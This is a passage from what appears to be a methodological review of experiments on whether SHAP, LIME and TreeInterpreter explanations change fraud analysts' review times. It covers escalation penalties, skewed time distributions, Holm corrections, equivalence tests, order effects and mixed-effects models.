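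A measured time would be better for this purpose than an assumed one. *DealsFlow* (2026), which tested a system that screens companies for venture capital investors, shows how much follow-up work can matter. Two analysts took an average of 44.69 minutes to assess an application manually and 18.85 minutes with the system, a saving of 57.8 percent. They spent half of the assisted time verifying and correcting the system's report, and leaving that out would have raised the apparent saving to 79 percent. The comparison covered only 20 applications and was not a controlled trial, so the exact figures matter less than the method.

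The same study also separated labour from elapsed time. An assessment took 24.98 minutes from start to finish, of which 18.85 minutes were human work and 6.13 minutes were the system running without an analyst. Escalated payments need the same distinction. A senior analyst might spend ten minutes on a case but wait until the next day for the customer to return a call, so 600 seconds may be a reasonable figure for the labour but far too low for the customer's wait.

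A test of whether explanations direct analysts to the important parts of the page should measure only the time they spend on the page, without the penalty. If the penalty is included, a list that makes analysts more hesitant can appear to take longer to read, and one that makes them overconfident can appear quick because they escalate less, even if their decisions get worse.

Because escalations are rare and carry a large time penalty, a few cases can also strongly affect the average. Each escalation adds 1.2 seconds to the average of a 500-case arm. Analysts escalated about 16 transactions with TreeSHAP and 11 with the score alone, and the five extra escalations account for 6 of the 16 additional seconds in TreeSHAP's average. The researchers found no significant difference in escalation rates between the two arms. The remaining 10 seconds are better evidence of the explanation's effect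 on reading.

The penalty also makes the averages noisier. Chance variation in the number of escalations would alone give the TreeSHAP difference a standard error of about 6 seconds. The evidence for a slowdown in reading may therefore be stronger than it appears from the published comparison, but confirming this would require the times for individual cases.

The size of the penalty can change which arm is fastest. With no penalty, the score with a random list is 11 seconds slower than the score alone. With a penalty of 1,800 seconds, it would be faster, averaging 70.7 seconds compared with 77.7. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried penalties of 0, 600 and 1,800 seconds in a sensitivity analysis, but they reported results only for their measure of lost revenue. The formula for that measure does not include the penalty, so the analysis gives no information about decision times.

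The reversal does not justify using random lists to save senior analysts' time, because it depends on about five transactions and the random arm came near the end of the experiment, when the analysts had more practice. But it does show why a single average is a poor summary of this experiment. Readers who have both the time before the penalty and the escalation rate can apply whatever penalty suits their own organisation.

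### What the placebo lists show

The published average decision time is 67.3 seconds with TreeSHAP and 56.3 seconds with random lists, a gap due entirely to the penalty for escalations. Analysts escalated 3.2 percent of transactions with TreeSHAP and 1.2 percent with random lists, and that difference adds 12 seconds to TreeSHAP's average. Without the penalty, TreeSHAP is 1 second faster.

The times without the penalty are similar for three very different lists: 48.1 seconds with TreeSHAP, 48.8 with TreeInterpreter and 49.1 with random features. All three are 10 or 11 seconds slower than the score alone. The simplest interpretation is that analysts spent about ten seconds on a list of six features, and that it made little difference whether those features had moved the score.

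This supports the view that an explanation is mainly one more thing to read. If the content of TreeSHAP's lists had helped analysts find the decisive information, they should have been clearly faster than with random features, but they were no faster. They did notice that the placebos were poor, and rated the quality of the available information much lower in those arms.

Analysts took longest with the irrelevant lists, at 52.6 seconds. Perhaps they paused over odd details, such as the number of cents in the price, or checked them against the transaction. But the difference from the random lists is only 3.5 seconds and may be due to chance.

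Only the LIME result suggests that the content of explanations might matter. Without the penalty, analysts were 7 seconds faster with LIME than with random lists. LIME's lists had been the most repetitive in 2021, so analysts may have learned to skip familiar lines. LIME was also the slowest of the three methods in 2021, so its better result in 2024 is weak evidence about its content.

The order of the arms adds some doubt to all of these comparisons. Analysts saw TreeSHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, so practice may have made the placebos look faster than they would have been earlier. If so, the content of the real explanations could have saved some time compared with a meaningless list. It did not save enough to make up for the time the list took, since analysts were faster with the score and no list.

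## Testing the difference and correcting for many comparisons

Even if explanations had no effect, two arms would rarely have the same average time, because some transactions are harder and analysts sometimes work more slowly. Researchers therefore calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if chance were the only cause. Jesus et al. and Amarasinghe et al. both treated p-values below 0.10 as significant, a more lenient threshold than the usual 0.05.

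The 2024 p-values come from tests that compared mean times, and the 2021 p-values come from tests that compared ranks. On data like review times, the two kinds of test can give opposite results.

### Why review times are skewed

Review times can't fall below zero seconds but can easily reach ten minutes, so most cluster at the short end and a few very slow reviews form a long tail. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017) warn in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* that extreme values are very common in this kind of data and that how researchers handle them can change the conclusions.

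In 2024, the 600-second escalation penalty made the tail even longer. Because the tail affects the mean much more than the median, the two can point in opposite directions, as in this invented sample of five reviews per arm:

| | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Review times | 20, 25, 30, 34 and 141 s | 35, 38, 40, 42 and 45 s |
| Mean | 50 s | 40 s |
| Median | 30 s | 40 s |
| Geometric mean | 37.3 s | 39.9 s |
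| Slowest review | 141 s | 45 s |

The arm with the explanation has the lower mean and the higher median. Most reviews took longer with the explanation, but the score-only arm had one very slow case.

### What each test compares

A t-test compares means. It divides the difference between them by its standard error, a measure of how much that difference would vary from one sample to another:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

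Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of each arm, $s$ is its standard deviation and $n$ is its number of reviews. One very long review shifts the mean in the numerator and increases the standard deviation in the denominator.

The Mann-Whitney test ranks all the reviews from fastest to slowest and uses only the ranks. This amounts to pairing every review in one arm with every review in the other and counting how often each arm is faster. The invented sample has 25 such pairs, and the score-only review is faster in 20 of them, or 80 percent. If the arms were the same, the expected figure would be 50 percent. The 141-second review counts only as the slowest, so the result would be the same if it had taken an hour. The Kruskal-Wallis test extends the method to three or more arms.

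Another option is to take the logarithm of each time before comparing means, as in the 2026 fraud study. This gives a ratio of geometric means. In the sample, reviews with the explanation are about 7 percent slower on this measure.

Five reviews per arm are too few to establish anything. But with 250 reviews per arm in the same proportions, the explanation arm would be significantly faster by a t-test and significantly slower by a Mann-Whitney test, both with p below 0.001. Both results would be correct, because the explanation would have reduced total review time while making most reviews longer.

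The mean matters for staffing because multiplying it by the number of cases gives the total workload. The median better describes an ordinary review. Some researchers prefer a compromise such as the 20 percent trimmed mean, which drops the fastest and slowest fifths of the times and averages the rest. *Using Simulations to Explore Sampling Distributions* (2025) applies it to reaction times. In a fraud queue, though, the slowest fifth of reviews may account for much of the total review time.

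The Mann-Whitney test is a comparison of medians only if the two distributions have the same shape, though many people describe it that way regardless. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, points out that the test can give a small p-value because one group is more spread out, even when the means and medians are equal.

Studies often report mean times but test for differences in ranks. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* gives mean times between 41.2 and 57.2 seconds for its five groups, then uses a Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares ranks. This is probably harmless there, because the groups' standard deviations were all between 24 and 28 seconds and no group seems to have had a much longer tail than the others. The 2021 fraud study also reported means and tested ranks, but its result is more puzzling.

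### A puzzle in the 2021 p-values

Jesus and colleagues first ran a Kruskal-Wallis test and found significant differences between the arms. They then used Mann-Whitney tests to compare each explanation method with the data-only arm and adjusted the p-values for the number of tests.

| Method | Mean saving against data only | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 9.21 s | 0.0001 |
| SHAP | 13.78 s | between the other two |
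| TreeInterpreter | 16.47 s | 0.09 |

The method with the smallest mean time saving has by far the lowest p-value, and the method with the largest saving has the highest. Sample size can't explain this, because it was the same for all three methods.

A likely explanation is that the ranks and the means order the conditions differently. If most LIME reviews were quick and a few were very slow, like the score-only reviews in the invented sample, the slow ones would raise LIME's mean without much effect on its ranks. TreeInterpreter could have had the opposite pattern, with ordinary reviews almost as long as with data only but fewer very long ones.

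The p-values and sample sizes also roughly indicate the size of the rank differences. If reviews with both explanation methods ranked faster than data-only reviews, a randomly chosen LIME review would have been quicker than a randomly chosen data-only review about 60 percent of the time. For TreeInterpreter, the figure would be about 55 percent.

This would also change what the significant difference between LIME and TreeInterpreter means. Jesus and colleagues took it as evidence that TreeInterpreter was faster, but if LIME had the larger rank advantage over the data-only condition, the difference would probably favour LIME, and TreeInterpreter's 7.26-second advantage in mean time would be untested.

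This is inference, and there are other possible explanations. The researchers may have swapped the two p-values in the text, in which case the ranks and means would agree. Or LIME reviews may have ranked significantly slower than data-only reviews despite their lower mean time, since a p-value doesn't indicate the direction of a difference. The medians would probably show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't report them.

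Until someone publishes the medians or the individual times, the 2021 p-values are evidence that the distributions of review times differed, but not that any particular number of seconds is a reliable saving. The same limit applies to the comparison with the score-only arm, where Jesus and colleagues found no significant difference in rank but did not test whether LIME's extra 5.68 seconds in the mean could be due to chance.

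Amarasinghe and colleagues compared decision times with Student's t-tests in 2024, so their p-values refer to differences between the published means. The standard version of this test assumes that the arms are equally variable, but unequal variability would matter little with 500 transactions in every arm. The size of the escalation penalty would have had little effect on a rank test, because adding 600 seconds already puts a case among the slowest, and adding 1,800 would leave it there.

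### How the Holm correction works

Every extra test is another chance for a false positive. If explanations had no effect, three independent tests at the 10 percent level would have a 27 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. With 21 such tests, the chance would be 89 percent. Statisticians call this probability the family-wise error rate, where the family is the set of tests considered together.

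The simplest way to control it is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. The Holm correction, published by Sture Holm in 1979, gives the same protection but finds more real effects. For a family of $m$ tests, it has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by $m$, the next by $m-1$, and so on, until the largest is multiplied by 1.
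3. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, raise it to match. Cap all values at 1.
4. Compare each adjusted value with the chosen threshold.

The multiplier can fall after each significant result because fewer tests could still produce a false positive. If the smallest p-value reflects a real effect, at most $m-1$ such tests remain, and the correction only has to cover those.

Jesus and colleagues used Holm's method in 2021 but did not say which tests were in the family. Amarasinghe and colleagues do not mention a correction for their 2024 tests. Applying Holm to the three explanation methods, each compared with the score alone, gives:

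| Method | Published p-value | Multiplier | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | 0.01 | 3 | 0.03 |
| TreeInterpreter | 0.03 | 2 | 0.06 |
| LIME | above 0.10 | 1 | above 0.10 |

Both slowdowns remain significant at the researchers' chosen 10 percent level, but only TreeSHAP's is significant at 5 percent. The researchers' regressions gave p-values of 0.02 and 0.03. The Holm correction raises both to 0.06, so neither slowdown is significant at 5 percent in that analysis.

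### Which tests belong in the family

Seven arms make 21 possible pairs. If the correction covers all 21 comparisons, the score's improvement over data only remains significant, with an adjusted p-value of 0.0021 (21 times 0.0001), but the slowdowns do not.

The exact adjusted p-values for the slowdowns depend on comparisons that the researchers did not report, such as LIME against data only. Some of these may have had p-values below 0.01, which would reduce TreeSHAP's multiplier from 20 to as little as 15. Its adjusted p-value would then be between 0.15 and 0.20, and TreeInterpreter's above 0.40.

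An intermediate choice is to compare all five lists, including the two placebos, with the score alone. TreeSHAP's adjusted p-value is then 0.05 and TreeInterpreter's is 0.12, so only TreeSHAP is significant at the 10 percent level.

The family of three tests is the most defensible, because it matches both the researchers' main hypothesis and the choice a company faces when its analysts already see the score. Tests of the improvement from data only to the score, and of the differences between placebos, address other questions. Correcting for those tests too would make the conclusion about TreeSHAP depend on how many other arms the researchers happened to include.

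The larger family would be right for someone who looked through all the pairs and reported whichever stood out. One could also argue for including more outcomes, since the researchers tested lost revenue, accuracy and escalation rates as well as time. If the family included both lost revenue and decision time, it would have six tests, and the adjusted p-value for TreeSHAP's slowdown would be 0.06. Researchers can avoid this argument by specifying the family before they see the data.

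Researchers can also reduce the number of tests. Amarasinghe and colleagues combined the three explanation methods into one group and compared it with the score alone. The combined group was about 12 seconds slower (p = 0.03). If this comparison is the main test, it needs no correction, but it doesn't show which method to avoid. Using fewer arms also reduces the number of tests. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on emergency medical decisions, compared three kinds of AI support, so a Holm correction for every pair covered only three tests.

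None of these choices makes a time saving more likely. The correction weakens the claim that explanations slow analysts down, but it doesn't change the estimated slowdowns.

The 2026 study has a similar problem. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues estimated the effect of eight versions of SHAP at three points in the distribution of review times, 24 estimates in all, and they do not mention correcting for multiple tests. If no version had any effect, one would expect about one false positive at the 5 percent level.

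The largest slowdown came from the version that replaces absent features with zero. It made very quick reviews 29 percent longer, typical reviews 16 percent longer and very slow reviews 3 percent longer. Reading the explanation may take a few seconds in every case, which would lengthen short reviews by a larger percentage than long ones.

Based on the published standard errors, only the increases of 29 and 16 percent would remain statistically significant after a Holm correction across all 24 estimates, with adjusted p-values of roughly 0.01. This supports the researchers' conclusion that no version reliably saved time, but their statement that the choice of version has no meaningful effect on review time is too strong.

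### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

A p-value above the threshold can mean that the effect is tiny or that the experiment was too imprecise to detect it. LIME's non-significant slowdown of 6.4 seconds in 2024 is an example.

TreeSHAP's difference of 16.0 seconds and p-value of 0.01 imply a standard error of about 6 seconds. If LIME's standard error was similar, the 90 percent confidence interval for its effect runs from about 4 seconds faster to 16 seconds slower. The data are therefore compatible with LIME having no effect or slowing review as much as TreeSHAP did.

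An equivalence test can provide evidence that an effect is negligible. The researcher first chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The usual procedure then consists of two one-sided tests. One tests whether the true difference is above $-\Delta$, and the other whether it is below $+\Delta$. If $d$ is the observed difference and $SE$ its standard error, a large sample shows equivalence at the 5 percent level when

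$$\frac{d + \Delta}{SE} > 1.645 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{d - \Delta}{SE} < -1.645$$

Two one-sided tests, each at the 5 percent level, show equivalence only when the whole 90 percent confidence interval falls inside the margin. Suppose an explanation adds 1 second and the margin is 5 seconds in either direction. With a standard error of 2 seconds, the two test statistics are 3 and −2, so the arms are equivalent. With a standard error of 6 seconds, they are 1 and about −0.7, so the experiment is inconclusive. An ordinary t-test would show no significant difference in either case.

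The 2024 experiment was too imprecise to show equivalence within 5 seconds. The 90 percent interval for each method is about 20 seconds wide, so it could not fit between −5 and +5 seconds even if the observed difference were zero.

However, a company considering explanations to save time only needs to rule out a worthwhile saving, which is easier. For TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, the whole 90 percent interval is on the slower side, and for LIME it excludes savings of more than about 4 seconds. These calculations use the published times, which include the escalation penalty, and do not correct for the order in which analysts saw the arms. They are still better evidence against a large saving than a non-significant result would be.

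The right margin depends on the queue. At the merchant, five seconds a case would add up to about 47 hours over the eight weeks. A large department might ignore that, but a team of three analysts probably wouldn't.

### An equivalence test for SHAP

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) used equivalence tests to study a task similar to fraud review. The 159 participants, mostly students, each took part in one of two experiments. They had to decide whether a model was right to mark each case as positive. Everyone saw the model's score, with or without a SHAP explanation.

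In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether people in a census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year, using five features such as capital gains. To measure accuracy, the researchers showed each of ten cases twice, first without the SHAP explanation and then with it. Participants were right 59 percent of the time without the explanation and 61 percent with it. The difference was not significant, and the equivalence test showed it was smaller than the margin of 5 percentage points.

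Weerts and colleagues measured mental effort on a separate set of cases, five without SHAP followed by five with it. Participants rated their effort on a nine-point scale, averaging 4.74 without SHAP and 4.81 with it. This difference was also equivalent to zero, within a margin of half a point. The researchers made the tests stricter with a Bonferroni correction, which lowered the significance threshold for each one to 0.005.

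These results are stronger than ordinary null findings, but they apply to a small task with five features, which are easy to read without help. Weerts and colleagues expected SHAP to save time and effort only when a case had enough features.

The second experiment used 13 features and 57 participants, mainly graduate students, who predicted whether pupils would pass mathematics. Each of two groups saw SHAP explanations for a different half of the cases. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy or effort, but they did not run equivalence tests. The estimated effect on effort was an increase of 0.27 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.11 to 0.65. Because the interval extends beyond the half-point margin, the experiment did not show that effort was equivalent with and without explanations on the larger task.

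Only this second experiment included an analysis of time. Weerts and colleagues fitted a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that allows participants and cases to differ. Its p-values assume that the residuals, the differences between the observed times and the model's predictions, are normally distributed. The residuals were not normal even after the researchers transformed the times, so they drew no conclusion about speed. However, their summary of the experiment lists task efficiency, their term for time, among the outcomes with no significant difference. Anyone who read only the summary could mistake this for evidence that SHAP has no effect on speed.

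The failure is unsurprising. In simulations for *Testing for normality in regression models* (2025), between 45 and 99 percent of datasets drawn from a skewed distribution failed a standard normality test, depending on the settings. Taking logarithms often reduces the skew, and *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) did this for decision times, but some decision-time data remain skewed afterwards.

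*What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on AI advice for self-diagnosis, had the same problem with 648 response times and switched to a mixed-effects model based on the gamma distribution, which allows only positive values and has a long right tail. This model uses the original seconds and compares mean times as a ratio, so its results are easier to convert into hours of work than a comparison of ranks. Reanalysing Weerts and colleagues' times this way may still show whether the explanations affected speed.

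## Separating the explanation from practice, analysts and case difficulty

A statistical test can show that decision times in two arms differ by more than chance would produce, but not that the explanation caused the difference. If analysts have more practice by the time they reach one arm, or get harder transactions in it, their decision times will differ even when the screens are identical.

### Noise and bias

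A phone call, a slow connection or an unusually hard transaction can affect decision times in any arm. Over many cases these effects roughly balance out across arms, so they widen the confidence interval but don't bias the estimate.

Other conditions change together with the arm. If analysts review every score-only case in March and every explained case in April, anything else that changed between the two months becomes part of the result:

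$$\text{measured difference} = \text{effect of the explanation} + \text{effect of whatever else changed} + \text{chance}$$

A larger sample reduces only the random error. Suppose the explanation has no effect, but analysts are 3 seconds faster in the second month because of practice. With 500 cases per arm and a standard error of 6 seconds, the test would be unlikely to detect this difference. With 10,000 cases per arm, the standard error falls to about 1.3 seconds, and the difference becomes statistically significant and is wrongly attributed to the explanation. The Holm correction can't fix this because it guards against differences that arise by chance, and this one is caused by practice.

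The distractions and connection problems that Jesus and colleagues had not accounted for only added noise if they fell evenly across the 2021 arms. But the three stages ran one after another, so a few days of bad connections could have slowed one stage but not the others, biasing the comparison. They do not report when any problems happened.

The 2024 experiment was more exposed to this because it lasted longer. Without the escalation penalty, its 3,500 reviews add up to about 45 hours of work, or 15 hours for each analyst if they shared the cases equally. At three hours a week, that is at least five weeks. In interviews, the analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that managers frequently update their goals and that expected review speed varies with the time of year, for example around Black Friday. Such a change halfway through the experiment would have affected some arms and not others,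 though there is no evidence that one occurred.

The researchers assigned transactions to arms at random in both fraud experiments, so case difficulty mostly added noise. In a company's ordinary records, it would seriously bias the comparison. Suppose analysts can click to open an explanation that has no effect on their speed. They review 100 easy cases at 30 seconds each and 100 hard ones at 90 seconds each, and they open the explanation for 10 of the easy cases and 60 of the hard ones. Cases with an open explanation then average 81 seconds and the rest average 48, so the explanation appears to add 33 seconds.

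The mix of analysts can cause a similar error. If one analyst averages 30 seconds per case and two others average 60, an arm they share equally averages 50 seconds. If the fast analyst does half of the cases in another arm, that arm averages 45. In 2021, the three analysts had equal shares of the cases, which prevented this error. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that they had too few analysts to control for differences such as experience.

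### Why the explanations came last

Explanations always came last in both the 2021 and 2024 studies, so neither study separated differences between the arms from the effects of practice. Jesus and colleagues chose this order so that analysts could "incrementally stabilize their mental model of the task" as each new kind of information arrived.

Starting with the barest screen keeps earlier explanations from affecting the data-only results. An analyst who has already seen a few hundred explanations knows which features the model tends to use, and can't forget them when the researchers remove the explanation from the screen. But analysts also have more practice at each new stage, which makes the later arm in every comparison look faster. The last column below gives the 2024 differences without the escalation penalty.

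| Comparison | Later arm | Likely effect of practice | Difference in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only against data only | Score only | Makes the score look faster | 5.7 s faster |
| TreeSHAP against score only | TreeSHAP | Makes the explanation look faster | 10.0 s slower |
| Random list against TreeSHAP | Random list | Makes the placebo look faster | 1.0 s slower |

Practice may therefore account for some of the time that the score seemed to save. It can't account for the slowdown with TreeSHAP, because the analysts had more practice by then. If practice made them any faster, the explanation slowed them by more than 10 seconds.

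The 2021 comparison with the score-only condition needs the same adjustment. TreeInterpreter's 1.58-second advantage might be due entirely to practice, and LIME's 5.68-second disadvantage might be an underestimate. The fixed order therefore makes a hidden time saving less likely in both studies, unless something else slowed the analysts in the last stage.

### Could the slowdown have been novelty?

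One possible cause is that the list was new to the analysts. People often slow down when an unfamiliar element appears on a screen they know well, and speed up once they learn what to do with it. TreeSHAP, the first explanation in 2024, had the longest published decision time of the five lists. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts were getting better at ignoring explanations by the time they reached the placebos.

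The 2024 averages don't fit a purely temporary novelty effect very well, because the effect would have to be either implausibly large or fairly long-lasting. Each analyst reviewed about 167 transactions with TreeSHAP, so an average slowdown of 10 seconds adds up to 28 extra minutes per analyst. If novelty slowed analysts only on their first 30 cases, it would have had to add 56 seconds to each, more than an entire score-only review took.

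The later arms are better evidence because the analysts had had more practice by then. They had finished the whole TreeSHAP arm before they reached TreeInterpreter, and the list looked the same on the screen, but they were still 10.7 seconds slower than with the score alone. With the random lists, which came last, they were 11.0 seconds slower. Only the LIME arm had a much smaller slowdown. Amarasinghe and colleagues observed an improvement from TreeSHAP to the random lists, but it comes entirely from the escalation penalty, so it doesn't show that analysts had learned to read or skip the lists faster.

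A novelty effect that fades over a longer period is harder to rule out. In their regular jobs, the analysts received periodic feedback on their performance, including examples they had misclassified, but the experiment gave them none. One analyst who had carefully checked the explanations expected to get faster after coming to trust them. Amarasinghe and colleagues propose training analysts on each arm, reviewing their performance, and timing only their later decisions. Until someone does this, the 2024 slowdown is evidence only about the first few hundred cases with explanations.

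The order of the methods may also explain why LIME was the slowest of the three explanation methods in 2021 but the fastest in 2024. If LIME came first in 2021, the first method was the slowest both times. Jesus and colleagues do not report the order of the methods within their explanation stage, so this is only a guess.

### Crossover designs

A crossover design removes a simple practice effect by having two groups go through the arms in opposite orders. Suppose a score-only review takes 45 seconds in the first half of an experiment, practice saves 8 seconds in the second half, and an explanation adds 5 seconds whenever it is on the screen:

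| | First half | Second half | Explanation minus score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Score only, 45 s | Explanation, 42 s | −3 s |
| Group 2 | Explanation, 50 s | Score only, 37 s | +13 s |
| Average | | | +5 s |

Practice lowers the difference by 8 seconds in Group 1 and raises it by 8 in Group 2, so averaging the two groups gives the true effect. In this example, a researcher with only Group 1 would report that the explanation saves 3 seconds. The 2021 and 2024 experiments had only the equivalent of Group 1.

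Weerts and colleagues' first SHAP experiment had the same weakness in its test of mental effort, because the cases with explanations always came second. Practice could have offset any extra effort the explanations required. Their second experiment used two groups, which made it closer to a crossover.

Crossovers have their own problem, which statisticians call carry-over. Group 2 might learn from the explanations which fields matter and keep using this knowledge after the explanations disappear, finishing score-only reviews in 33 seconds instead of 37. Its difference would rise to 17 seconds, and the average would rise to 7. The explanations would then appear to slow review more than they do, because they also sped up the reviews done without them. Drug trials deal with carry-over by waiting for the first drug to leave the body, but knowledge of fraud patterns doesn't fade after a predictable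 time.

A randomised within-analyst design assigns each case to an arm at random, so an analyst might see an explanation for one transaction and only the score for the next. Practice, tiredness and slow connections then affect all the arms about equally. The design also compares each analyst's own times across arms, so differences in speed between analysts largely cancel out. But analysts never get used to working with one screen, so if explanations save time only after weeks of uninterrupted use, the design will miss the saving.

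Amarasinghe and colleagues mixed two of their arms in this way, the random and irrelevant lists. The 3.5-second gap between these two placebos is therefore the only comparison in their experiment that is largely free of order effects, though it is also one of the least interesting. They could have mixed the score-only and explanation cases in the same way without extra analysts. Even running blocks in the order score, explanation, explanation, score would have cancelled a steady practice effect for each analyst.

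### What a mixed-effects model can adjust for

Randomisation balances the arms on average, but any particular experiment will have some imbalance left. A mixed-effects model estimates the effect of the arm while adjusting for the analyst and the case. For analyst $i$ and case $j$, a typical model of decision time $t$ is

$$\log(1 + t_{ij}) = \mu + \beta_{\text{arm}} + \gamma \log n_{ij} + \lambda u_j + a_i + c_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

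Here $\mu$ is the baseline, $\beta_{\text{arm}}$ is the effect of the arm, $n_{ij}$ is the number of cases the analyst has reviewed so far, and $u_j$ is the flagging model's uncertainty about the case. The term $a_i$ allows each analyst to be generally fast or slow, $c_j$ allows each case to be generally easy or hard, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining variation. The effects of the arm, practice and uncertainty are fixed effects, which the regression estimates directly. The analyst and case terms are random effects, which the regression treats as draws from a wider population of analysts and cases in order to estimate how much they vary.

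The random effects also prevent the common mistake of treating reviews by the same analyst as independent, which can make standard errors too small. A hundred reviews by one person contain less information about analysts in general than one review each by a hundred people, because one person's habits affect all of that person's reviews.

Because the model predicts the logarithm of review time, the effect of an arm is a multiplier. If $\beta_{\text{arm}}$ is 0.148, then $e^{0.148}$ is 1.16, and a review that would have taken 40 seconds takes about 46. A multiplier suits review times better than a fixed number of added seconds if explanations take longer to check on complicated cases.

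No statistical model can fully correct for the fixed order of the earlier experiments. In 2024, nobody reviewed a score-only case after seeing explanations, so the effect of the arm cannot be separated from the effect of the stage. If researchers had the individual times in order, they could measure how fast analysts improved within each arm and extend that trend into the next, but this would work only if learning followed a smooth curve. It would also not reveal whether a manager had given a new instruction on the day explanations were introduced.

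### The 2026 experiment

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues combined a randomised within-participant design with mixed-effects models. The 37 participants completed about 100 reviews each. They always saw the model's score, so the control arm showed the score without an explanation.

Apart from the five professional fraud analysts, many participants knew more about machine learning than about the cases. Of the 37 participants, 25 were already familiar with Shapley values and 18 rated their knowledge of machine learning as high. For each of the five datasets, most participants reported no expertise in the subject. The cases ranged from pregnancies described by six clinical features to card payments described by 54 features. The scores came from two kinds of model, logistic regression and LightGBM, which builds a series of decision trees.

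All eight versions of the explanation used the same display and differed only in content, and participants did not know which version they were seeing. A neural network trained to predict Shapley values produced the explanations almost instantly, so no version took longer to load than another. Participants had to submit a decision on each case before moving to the next, and they could not go back.

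The statistical model of decision time included the SHAP version, the dataset, the type of predictive model, that model's uncertainty, the error in its score, and participants' experience and self-rated expertise. The paper does not list the random effects, so it is unclear whether the analysis estimated a separate difficulty for each case or used measures such as uncertainty to account for difficulty.

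The table gives each version's estimated effect on median review time, where 1.10 would mean 10 percent slower than with no explanation. The versions differ in what they substitute for an absent feature. The intervals and p-values are approximate, calculated from the published factors and standard errors, with a Holm correction across the eight medians.

| What replaces an absent feature | Time factor | 95% interval | p-value | Holm-adjusted |
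|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.16 | 1.07 to 1.26 | 0.0006 | 0.005 |
| Any value in a range, all equally likely | 1.11 | 1.02 to 1.21 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Values from real cases, each feature drawn separately | 1.06 | 0.97 to 1.16 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Values from real cases that resemble this one | 1.05 | 0.97 to 1.13 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Values from cases with a chosen range of scores | 1.04 | 0.95 to 1.14 | 0.42 | 1 |
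| The feature's mean | 1.03 | 0.95 to 1.11 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Values from real cases, drawn together | 1.01 | 0.93 to 1.09 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Values from altered cases with a different prediction | 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.08 | 1 | 1 |

None of the eight versions made the typical review faster. Even the most favourable interval excludes a time saving of more than about 8 percent, or about 3 seconds on a 40-second review. This is the best evidence in the three fraud-related studies against a large time saving, since practice and order can't easily explain the result.

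The evidence is weaker for professional analysts working in a live queue. Most participants were not professionals, and many of the cases had far less to read than a merchant's transaction page, so an explanation could save less reading. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues acknowledge that a controlled experiment can't capture longer-term learning and adaptation.

### The zero baseline and "no meaningful impact"

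The zero version's 16 percent slowdown is still significant after the correction, by a wide margin, but the 11 percent slowdown in the next row is not. This doesn't fit the researchers' statement that the choice of version has "no meaningful impact" on review time.

The discrepancy arises partly because the researchers emphasise the slowest reviews. Their summary of the time results concerns these reviews, which they call complex cases, and their chart shows decision-time effects only for them. The factors there range from 0.88, with the feature's mean, to 1.15, with altered cases, and neither would survive a Holm correction across the eight versions. The summary is reasonable for the slowest reviews, but it leaves out the clearest effect in the researchers' table, which is for typical reviews.

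Zero may be a poor choice because it often isn't a neutral value. An explanation that compares a 70-year-old applicant with someone aged zero, for example, may credit age with a strange contribution. Participants also tended to rate this version as confusing. A company that wants to use SHAP can avoid it without slowing review, since several other versions had factors close to 1.

### Practice and uncertainty had larger effects

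The same model shows how much other conditions matter. These are the estimates for a typical review:

| Variable | Time factor |
|---|---|
| Experience, per unit of log case count | 0.79 |
| Model uncertainty, per unit of entropy | 1.23 |
| Professional analyst | 0.88 |
| Error in the model's score | 1.00 |
| Zero version of SHAP | 1.16 |

Reviews took longer when the model was uncertain, as measured by entropy, which is highest when the model gives the two possible outcomes equal probability. Whether the model's score was close to the truth made no difference. This makes sense, because participants could see an uncertain score but not the right answer. Professional analysts were about 12 percent faster than other participants on typical reviews and about 10 percent slower on very slow ones, although the latter difference was not significant.

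The factors for experience and uncertainty are hard to convert into percentages because the paper does not define a unit of either. Researchers often standardise such variables, so that one unit is a standard deviation. Readers can check the units in the script for the response-time analysis, which is part of *SHAP Value Function Evaluation*, the code and data that the fraud-prevention company Feedzai released for the study.

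The estimated effect of experience is probably similar whether the variable is measured in natural-log units or standardised. If it is in natural-log units, each doubling of the number of cases reviewed multiplies decision time by $0.79^{\ln 2}$, or 0.85, a 15 percent reduction. If it is standardised, the reduction depends on the variable's spread. For someone who reviews 100 cases, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the case count is about 0.9, and the reduction per doubling is 16 percent.

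The estimated effect of uncertainty on review time depends on how entropy was scaled. If it was standardised, reviews become 23 percent longer with each standard deviation. If it wasn't, and the researchers used natural logarithms, entropy for two outcomes can't exceed 0.69, so a one-unit increase is impossible. Going from complete certainty to a 50–50 prediction would then add only about 15 percent to review time.

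On any of these interpretations, ordinary conditions can affect decision time as much as the worst explanation does. The zero version slows participants by about as much as doubling their practice speeds them up. In a fixed-order experiment, practice could therefore cancel out the slowdown completely if a participant had an average of 50 previous cases in one arm and 100 in the next.

### Applying the practice estimate to the 2024 study

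This estimate also gives a rough idea of how much practice could have distorted the 2024 results. Suppose the three analysts improved at the same rate as the 2026 participants, by 15 percent per doubling, and reviewed 167 transactions each per arm. The effect of practice then depends on how many similar cases they had already reviewed:

| Similar cases reviewed before the experiment | Score only against data only | First explanation arm against score only |
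|---|---|---|
| None | 30% faster | 12% faster |
| 1,000 | 3% faster | 3% faster |
| 10,000 | 0.4% faster | 0.4% faster |

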